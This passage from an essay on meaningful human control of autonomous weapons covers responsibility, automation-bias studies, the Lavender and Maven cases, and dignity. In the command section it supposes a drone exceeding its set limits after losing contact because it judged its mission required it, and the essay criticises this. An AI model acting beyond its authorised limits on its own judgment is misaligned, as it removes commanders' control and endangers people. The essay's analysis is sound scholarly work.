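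In the direct case, the system consists of the operator, the drone and the video link. It responds to the operator's reasons, because he would not have fired if he had recognised the target as a farmer. If the video is usually clear enough to tell a tool from a rifle and he misread it once, the system may still track the facts well enough, because tracking concerns how it would behave across many situations. If nobody could tell them apart at that distance, the system fails to track the most important fact, even though a person chose the target. The tracing condition is easy to meet, because the operator knows what his missile will do and that others will hold him responsible.

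In the approval case, the operator's judgement improves the tracking if he would have looked and refused had the video clearly shown a man hoeing. If he would have approved anyway, he is like the person with the light bulb, and the system tracks only as well as the software does. He may also fail the tracing condition, because he knows he will take the blame but doesn't know what the software mistakes for a fighter. The commander who set up the procedure might meet that condition instead.

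The drone in the delegated case responds to an outline. That can be good enough if everyone with that outline is a fighter, which the commander can sometimes ensure by choosing where and when to use the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. But farmers work beside this track, so the outline is as poor a guide as the snow, and tracing depends on whether the commander knows the outline is unreliable there.

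The mine responds only to weight. It would explode under a farmer, a fighter or a cow, so it does not track the difference between them. But it easily meets the tracing condition, because the officer who ordered it laid understands how a mine works and knows that people will blame him if a farmer steps on it.

The mine example therefore shows that someone can be to blame for a death even when the weapon fails to track the relevant facts. The officer's decision was responsive to reasons, and if he knew that farmers used the track, he decided badly. Blame depends mainly on tracing, while tracking does more to keep the farmer alive. Tracing can also help protect him, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone in the chain able and motivated to prevent the harm.

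### Whose reasons

The tracking condition requires that the reasons be human, but they could be those of the operator, the commander, the designers or the legislators. Meaningful human control is also compatible with very bad conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that both conditions are satisfied, because the weapon did what she wanted and she is culpable.

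This is right about her culpability, but it creates a problem for tracking. If the relevant reasons are the commander's own, a ruthless officer controls an indiscriminate weapon better than a conscientious officer does, because she does not mind whom it kills. But if the relevant reasons are the law's, the ruthless officer lacks control even though she got exactly what she wanted.

One response, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020), is to classify reasons and agents by how they relate to what the system does. The paper uses cars with an autopilot as its example. A driver may want to get home quickly, while the public authorities want everyone to obey the speed limit, and the car should give priority to the limit. A weapon could likewise follow the commander's choice of objective only within limits set by law. This settles the ruthless officer's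 case by adding a moral judgement about which reasons take priority, so control no longer means just getting the machine to do what its user wants.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for meaningful human control*, argues that if tracking is to play an important part in deciding who is responsible, the theory must hold that reasons are agent-relative. Such reasons belong to particular people, as an officer's special duty to protect her own soldiers does. Other reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent a shot that would kill a child. The requirement conflicts with many versions of consequentialism, on which everyone has the same reasons to bring about the best results. In the delegated case, if the commander, the engineer and the minister all had the same reasons to spare the farmer, a drone that responded to those reasons would be responding to all three people equally, and tracking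 could not single out any of them. A defender could use tracing to identify who is responsible and tracking only to judge whether the system behaves acceptably.

Even when everyone agrees on whose reasons count, those reasons sometimes make neither of two options better, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Suppose a drone could circle for another minute to get a clearer view of the man, which would protect him if he is a farmer but expose nearby soldiers if he is a fighter. A conscientious commander might find either choice defensible. If the drone attacks at once, it does not act against the commander's reasons, but he cannot explain to the man's family why it did not wait, because his reasons did not favor attacking over waiting.

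### Understanding a system that learned

Tracing requires somebody to understand the weapon, and Kozlovski asks how well they must understand it. Knowing how the system typically behaves might be enough, or the person might need an expert's knowledge of its inner workings. The theory is deliberately open on this point so that designers can adapt it to different uses.

Amoroso and Tamburrini require that operators be able to make sense of the information the machine processes and get an account of why it proposes an attack. They judged that deep neural networks mostly could not meet this standard, and concluded that weapons that cannot meet it are incompatible with meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre set a lower standard, requiring that trained operators clearly understand how the weapon will function in certain environments and where its limits are.

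The lower standard is reasonable for familiar conditions. A dog handler cannot read a dog's brain but may know well how it behaves near sheep. But knowledge of past behaviour does not cover mistakes that nobody has discovered. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it is not, and he cannot see how it reached its advice. The philosophers who devised the example conclude that he is not to blame for the discrimination, because he did not know enough about what he was doing. The operator who trusts a well-tested system in the approval case could offer the same excuse.

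But blame does not always require the high standard. A commander who knows that nobody can explain the drone's errors is at fault if he takes no precautions against them, as with other foreseeable types of mistake. The standard matters more for answerability, since someone who knows only that the drone is usually right cannot explain why it attacked the farmer.

The task is demanding even by the lower standard. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslav tribunal whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, lists the things a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. These include the drone's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its supervisors are trained. A commander who is formally given this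 duty may still be unable to carry it out.

### Missing control or missing responsibility

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the whole debate has misidentified the problem. They deny that there are responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Anyone who believes in a responsibility gap holds that blame is fitting for what a machine did and that no human being can be blamed for it.
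2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and the two parts of the belief contradict each other.

In their view, every supposed gap is either an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or a death for which somebody deserves it indirectly, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think people overlook the first possibility because they imagine a human being in the machine's place, as Sparrow did with his pilot. A young child would be a better comparison, and nobody is troubled when one escapes blame.

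The argument refutes a gap defined in that way, though its third step is open to doubt, since a man who has lost all his money arguably still has a reason to repay what he borrowed. More importantly, nobody needs to define the gap like that, because we can say without contradiction that blame seems called for although no one meets the conditions for it. The argument also doesn't answer Sparrow's claim about respect, since calling the deaths accidents would not make anyone responsible for them.

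Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose that a machine has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and this exposes others to unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Both may cause terrible harm, but only the drunk driver lacks the control he should have. The people who make and regulate a machine have a duty to close such gaps, and they breach it by leaving a gap open, even if luck prevents any accident.

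There are four ways to close a control gap. Engineers could in theory build a machine that is itself a moral agent. They could instead give operators meaningful control over the machine, or add safety barriers. Regulators could restrict where it operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A drone that mistakes hoes for rifles has a control gap from the day it enters service, and anyone who knows this must fix the drone, supervise it or keep it away from farms.

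Critics object that this would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher. Their claim that a control gap always comes from a failure by the people behind the machine is less secure. If a hidden defect escaped every reasonable test, the drone may be too dangerous to use even though no one did anything wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that a risk is unacceptable only if someone could have known about it, but then there would be no control gap even when an undiscoverable defect caused the drone to kill the farmer.

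### Where control could sit

Asaro wants a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Article 36 bases a similar requirement on the law, which addresses its rules to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and therefore to people. One attack may include several shots at several objects, but it needs limits in space and time. Otherwise an army could call a month of drone flights over a whole province a single attack, approve it once and technically comply with the rule. The hour-long search in the delegated case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. On Asaro's view, the search lacks meaningful control because nobody decides to attack the farmer.

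Others locate control in the whole targeting process. The researcher Merel Ekelhof has pointed out that many people share in the decision before a weapon is launched, by choosing objectives, gathering intelligence, estimating civilian harm and selecting the weapon. Mark Roorda argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as he intends, and that a commander who does not follow them is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that planning works for a target that people have identified beforehand, such as a particular bridge, but much less well for targets that the weapon finds as it goes, like the farmer, whom nobody planning the drone's mission could have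 assessed.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) proposes replacing control with command. Many Western armies use mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The proposal would treat machines similarly and secure accountability at the level of the whole military unit.

In their example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it goes ahead because delay would endanger the soldier. The commander approves the detour afterwards. Going ahead and getting approval later is sensible for an ambulance, but if an armed drone exceeded its limits because it had lost contact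 and determined that its mission required it, later approval would not help the person it killed.

Hepworth and colleagues also hold that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to a weapon's use. That is true of causal and role responsibility, but it does not show that anyone in the chain is to blame. The comparison with human subordinates is weakest on this point, because command responsibility requires a subordinate to commit a crime, which a drone cannot do.

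People could also exercise control before any mission by testing a weapon and approving it for particular uses, which Heller calls "meaningful human certification". Testers work without the pressure of combat, can study thousands of engagements and can reject a weapon that confuses tools with rifles. Horowitz and Scharre make design and testing one of their three components of meaningful human control, and they cite American requirements for time limits on operation, protection against tampering and realistic trials against adversaries who adapt. But testers cannot know who will be on a particular track on a particular day. Article 36 also objects to relying on national weapon reviews, because reviewers apply legal tests that assume human judgement over each attack, and those tests weaken if the weapon's autonomy stretches the meaning of "an attack".

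Under each of these arrangements, people have duties and help cause the outcome, and a state can pay compensation. The arrangements differ more in the other kinds of responsibility.

| Where people exercise control | Answerability | Blameworthiness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack | The operator can say why he attacked this man, if he had the time and evidence to judge | The operator, if he was careless; his superiors, if they made a proper check impossible | An inquiry can start from one person's decision |
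| The whole targeting process | Planners can explain the area, the kind of target and the weapon | Anyone who was careless at their own stage, though small contributions are hard to separate | Investigators need records from every stage |
| Command | The commander can explain the purpose and the limits he set | The commander, if the limits were reckless | Investigators can examine his orders, but there is no human subordinate to try |
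| Testing and approval | Officials can explain why they thought the weapon fit for use | Testers and officials, if they were careless or hid a defect | Investigators need test records and laws that reach decisions made in peacetime |

Unless someone controls each attack, the farmer's family can't point to a person who had reasons for attacking him in particular. Careful testing and planning are still necessary, because an operator can do little with a badly tested weapon or a reckless plan. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* calls for control before, during and after use, which must include control over individual attacks at the lowest tactical level.

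Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the requirement with the weapon and its surroundings. By default, a person must select the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. A person may merely supervise, with the power to abort, when a weapon defends an occupied site or vehicle against incoming missiles. They would never allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation, which rules out the delegated case. They would let a person merely approve a program's choice if people had chosen the target during planning, or if the attack was in a place such as a desert or the high seas and someone had confirmed that no civilians were there. Neither exception covers a man whom software has just picked out on a farm track, so the approval case would fail their test even if the operator took longer than 20 seconds.

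## How much control people exercise in AI-assisted targeting

The operator in the approval case adds something to the software only if he would refuse a bad nomination. People who take advice from machines can show automation bias, a tendency to accept suggestions without checking them enough, or algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Researchers have tested for both in decisions about force, with conflicting results.

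### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants were asked which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, but nobody told them that its opinions were random.

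In the first experiment, 135 participants in a laboratory changed their identification of a target 58% of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 people online changed their identification 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. People followed a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box 65% of the time, so a humanlike robot had only slightly more influence.

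Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did give the robot more weight than it deserved. But they couldn't have discovered that, because nobody told them after each round who had been right. They were also unsure of their own answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and someone who half remembers a symbol has some reason to listen to a partner built to process images. They could look at the picture for as long as they wanted, but it no longer showed the symbol, so more time would not have helped them check their answers. An operator who sees only the software's conclusion about a man is in much the same position, so the experiment is better evidence about that kind of operator than about one with clear video.

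### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised with feedback and then had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants were told that its source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

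Participants changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice, a total that includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The far higher rates in the drone experiments exclude such rounds. With those rounds included, the drone experiments' rates were about 30% and 35%.

People's reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident in a technology when they know a little about it, then recognize its limits as they learn more. But the differences are modest, and switching was often the right choice because some of the advice was correct.

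### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of all trials with algorithmic advice, right or wrong, and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

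Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. This is roughly how a sensible operator should behave. However, the study can't show that military training was the cause, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret because it may include many rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any algorithmic advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

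Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real conditions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a targeting system in real use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

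This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. But the study compares two sources of advice, and a soldier can trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many strikes recommended by either. Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study, and one of Schneier's readers wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

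A smaller study suggests that people can distrust a machine and still be swayed by it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, even if more civilians died, 49% of the robot's group and 48% of the human's group changed their answers. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers did so again. Some cadets in the robot's group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but their group as a whole moved just as far as the human's group. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

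### From volunteers to trained crews

When trained crews can check the advice they are given, they probably follow bad advice less often than experiments on lay people suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result.

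Other differences between these experiments and real targeting suggest the opposite. About half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 good nominations in a row has less reason to check the next one closely. Real crews also get tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms as they grew tired.

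None of these experiments reproduced the pressure of a commander who wants more targets by morning. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that criticisms of one military system often do not apply to another. The experiments show that people sometimes defer to bad advice even when lives seem to depend on it, and that this varies greatly with the task and the person. We can't estimate from them how often a particular crew will do so in a war.

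### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these deaths to a series of human and machine failures. The automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, and the units were used to leaving the Patriot in its automated settings.

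In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. They had trained to recognise general kinds of threat but had little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and no good independent evidence. They also had a strong reason to believe the system, because they would die if it was right and they did nothing.

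The second incident involved even less human judgement. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. The order led to the launch, but apparently nobody had decided to shoot at that moment.

Distrust of a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues say that the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, and that the crew overrode it under stress. Whether distrust protects people depends on the advice being rejected, since an operator who wrongly rejects a proposed target spares a fighter but may kill civilians by wrongly rejecting a warning not to strike.

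### Lavender

*Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) examines Lavender, an Israeli program that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. Even so, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

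The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, likewise says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

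Both sides therefore accept that Lavender existed and that analysts used it. The number of names, the error rate and the 20 seconds are allegations by anonymous insiders, and researchers disagree about them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats the short checks as documented. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

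If the officers' account is right, the check could catch only women listed by mistake, because the militants they were after were men. It would miss a civilian man whose phone records resembled a militant's. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check would miss the men among them. The army did not necessarily attack all 3,700. The check would also miss the farmer in the approval case, since he is a man.

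Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation. Abraham's sources said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists after testing a sample, and did not require officers to look at the underlying intelligence. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such a policy may understand the software's limits and be doing the job as his superiors defined it. Kahn and colleagues say in general terms that such a failure would come from decisions higher up. In both the allegation and their reply, the most important choice, how much error to accept, lies with commanders rather than with the officers who approved the names.

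### The war with Iran

In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Before the war, an American army corps had used Maven to do work with about 20 people that had taken about 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed the American forces in the region, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could shorten processes from hours or even days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

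Cooper stated on record that American forces used AI and for what purpose, but the details of how they used it come mostly from the press. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, also cites reports that the American military used large language models in the war. She is unsure how far it has adopted AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

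Much less is known about how long commanders looked at each target, how often they refused one, and whether the software contributed to any particular civilian death. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision does not settle this, because it would be true even of an operator who approved every nomination after 20 seconds. The speed he described does not prove carelessness either, because if software collects in a minute what analysts used to collect in a day, commanders could spend longer judging each target and still attack sooner.

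### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a complex system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish drew on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design that had made those errors likely.

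Researchers have found the same danger in other fields. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) applies the term to medicine, where clinicians may become scapegoats for the failures of opaque software. *Who is controlling whom* warns that people who keep the final decision in security work could bear moral responsibility for the AI's mistakes.

Whether such a person is really responsible depends on what they could have done. Suppose the operator in the approval case sees a name, a score and a blurred image, and his orders give him 20 seconds to decide. He helped cause the farmer's death, and others can rightly ask him why he approved the strike. But the most careful operator could not have discovered the mistake, so he has a good excuse and would not be blameworthy even if he were punished.

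If the video clearly showed a man hoeing and the operator did not look, the operator is to blame, however badly the army designed the procedure. Elish's idea can mislead if it is taken to mean that anyone in a crumple zone is innocent. According to American investigators, the safety driver in the Uber crash had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault even though the company had given her a dull job and unsafe software. Several people can be to blame for one death, and a crumple zone is objectionable because it lets everyone but the person in it escape blame.

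An operator who knows he cannot check the nominations falls between these two cases. He may be at fault, by the reasoning that blames the driver with epilepsy, for continuing to approve strikes when he could have reported the problem or asked for another post. How much blame he deserves depends on how easily he could have done so. A conscript who would face prison for refusing is in a different position from a colonel who helped write the procedure.

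An army can punish an operator without settling any of this, because a reprimand or dismissal requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The rules may give him little protection. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australian doctrine has not settled what standard a soldier must meet when acting on an AI recommendation. The operator then resembles the official in Champagne and Tonkens' proposal who accepts blame in advance, but the operator has not volunteered or received high office in return.

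How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Operators and their superiors may both escape blame, as they did after the Kabul strike. Kneer and Christen's participants partly excused people who worked with AI. Operators may also excuse themselves. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets who played drone operators reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. That feeling might make them check less carefully, though it is not evidence that they were less responsible.

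### More time and better evidence

Adding a person does not automatically make decisions more accurate. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Adding people made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains when it was not. This is a serious problem if human approval is supposed to reduce mistakes, though an average over all errors can hide the ones that matter most in targeting. For example, an operator who stops ten good strikes and one attack on a farmer has lowered the system's accuracy, but many people would still want him there.

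Lengthening a 20-second check may help, but it is not enough. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make people follow the AI's mistakes more often, but it made the effects of doing so worse. The drone crew in Kabul had hours and still acted on a false belief.

Reviewing each name for longer would also take less time than armies might suggest. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take about 3,083 hours, which 20 officers working eight hours a day could finish in under three weeks. Five minutes may still be far too little to decide whether to kill someone, but even with a list that long, an army that spends only 20 seconds on each name does so by choice.

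Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. A similar method reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. An independent first judgement helps only if the operator has enough evidence to defend it.

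Better evidence is therefore the more important remedy, and it has to be able to prove the software wrong. In *Black Box Warfare*, more information made soldiers as willing to act on the software's advice as on a human officer's. That is an improvement only if the advice is good, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice removes a useful doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the best designs prompt users to verify the output themselves, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the farmer's case, a minute of unedited video would be a better check on the software than a list of the features that raised his score.

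Even good video comes too late to correct some errors. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software has removed options before the commander knows there was a choice. Davidovic sees a similar danger in AI agents that decide which sensors to consult and how to reconcile conflicting reports. In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and the agent infers the answer from a little blue, possibly the hostage's clothing, in three camera images. The commander can approve or reject that answer, but to judge it properly he would need to know what the agent had found in the other trucks and what it had ignored. Reconstructing this would take up time that the agent was meant to save.

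### Training, refusal and records

The West Point results give some support for training, but the kind of training matters. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI relied on it most, so a short course that mostly teaches soldiers what a system can do might make them worse at checking it. This is only a possibility, because they compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The Patriot crew were trained too, but they had not practised with false alarms. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Armies could likewise insert target nominations they know to be wrong, as long as a safeguard prevented anyone from acting on them. This would take little time and would measure how many errors operators catch.

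Formal authority to refuse is not enough. People in the drone experiments had that authority, and the robot told them that the decision was theirs. An operator also needs to be able to refuse without harming his career, and the default when he is unsure must be not to fire. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether an army treats judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. None of the experiments tested the effect of a superior punishing refusals or demanding a certain number of strikes, which may matter most.

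Records can show whether the operator had a chance to see the farmer, although they do not help him to do so at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions, and that people who review a system's overall performance need a record of actions rather than predictions. A useful record would include what was on the operator's screen, how long he looked, what he asked for and whether he had ever refused a nomination. Software can store all this without delaying a strike. Reviewers could then distinguish an operator who had no means of checking from one who did not bother, and protect the former from blame. They could also see who set the time limit. But the army has to be willing to use the record, and no one was punished for the Kabul strike even though there was video of it.

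All of these remedies become harder as the number of targets grows. Davidovic describes speed as one of the main causes of success in battle, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If each target needed four hours of human review, the human process would require 400 hours of review a year, while the AI system would require 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time. An army could pay for those reviewers, but it would lose some of the staff savings it bought the system to achieve.

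Shereshevsky is more worried about another effect of speed, which would remain even if every target were lawful. The law permits attacks on fighters but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they could not attack them all. If software removes that limit, people may approve each strike properly while nobody decides whether so many strikes are worth making. As one remedy, he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany discuss allowing software-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. The operator would then receive fewer nominations and have more time for each. He cannot make that change himself, because commanders decide how many targets to pursue and how many people will check them, and therefore how much control he has.

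## Whether being selected by a machine violates the victim's dignity

More time and better evidence would help the farmer, but in the other version of the four cases the man is a fighter and a lawful target, so there is no mistake to catch. If he is still wronged in the delegated case, the wrong must lie in how the drone selected him.

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was an early and prominent defender of the view that being selected by a machine violates the victim's dignity. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asked whether autonomous weapons can select targets as well as people do, and whether they should even if they can. He argued that "death by algorithm", without meaningful human control, violates a person's rights to life and dignity however accurate the algorithm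 is.

### Three accounts of dignity

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains that philosophers distinguish the dignity that every person has and cannot lose from kinds that vary, such as social standing or the bearing of someone like Nelson Mandela in adversity. This distinction resolves the apparent contradiction when people say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody could take it from them. An autonomous weapon cannot destroy the dignity that everyone has, but the people who use it might fail to respect that dignity, just as a thief violates someone's ownership of a bicycle without ending it.

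For Immanuel Kant, dignity is a worth beyond any price. It comes from autonomy, which he understood as the capacity to recognise universal moral principles and act on them. A drone is autonomous only in the sense that it works without further instructions. Nobody may treat people as mere things, because they have this moral capacity. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn applied the idea to weapons in 2013. They argued that although machines sometimes kill people by accident, anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Heyns likewise argued that the victim becomes an object to destroy, and that his death becomes indistinguishable from those of everyone else who happened to be within range.

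The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen, whose work Sharkey summarises, adds the Kantian objection that users of autonomous weapons face no physical risk while exposing their targets to more of it. She also argues that the weapons weaken the duty not to harm others, can cause humiliating injuries, such as the burns from certain Hellfire missiles, and harm civilians psychologically by their constant presence, and that using them treats people as disposable objects. Most of these objections apply equally to the piloted drone in the direct case, whose operator is just as safe and may fire the same missile. Only the objection about treating people as disposable objects could depend on who or what selects the target.

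The philosopher Jeremy Waldron traces dignity to rank. In ancient Rome, *dignitas* was the honour due to people of high office, and Waldron thinks the modern idea gives everyone the rank that once belonged to nobles. In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop considered whether this idea could support the case against autonomous weapons. The argument would be that if people outrank machines, a machine that attacks a person denies him the deference he deserves.

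Pop doubts that being selected by a machine violates the victim's dignity. The argument that it does would imply that viruses violate the dignity of the people they kill, and its defenders would have to explain why humans rank above an artificial intelligence without just favouring their own species. But usually nobody sends a virus, whereas a commander sends the drone, and the commander's choice to have a machine do the killing may insult the victim. At one time, only other lords could try an English lord for a serious crime. If human dignity means that everyone now has that rank, perhaps everyone may insist that only a person decides on their death. But even lords had no such privilege in battle, where a cannonball could kill them as it could anyone else.

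The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks people use "dignity" too freely, sometimes as a name for the whole of morality and sometimes just to express revulsion. He limits it to a short list of individual rights:

- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt
- to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision
- to receive support in severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
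- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and at the risk of severe harm.

On this account, autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live in dread of an unpredictable weapon and usually cannot get away from it. Soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, Birnbacher says, though a conscript often can't. None of the five rights fits the fighter on the track well. He has no time to feel humiliated if he dies instantly, and the army wants him out of the way rather than using him as a means to anything. Birnbacher adds that it makes no difference to victims whether the weapon can comprehend the value of human life, because a manned bomber is no better for them.

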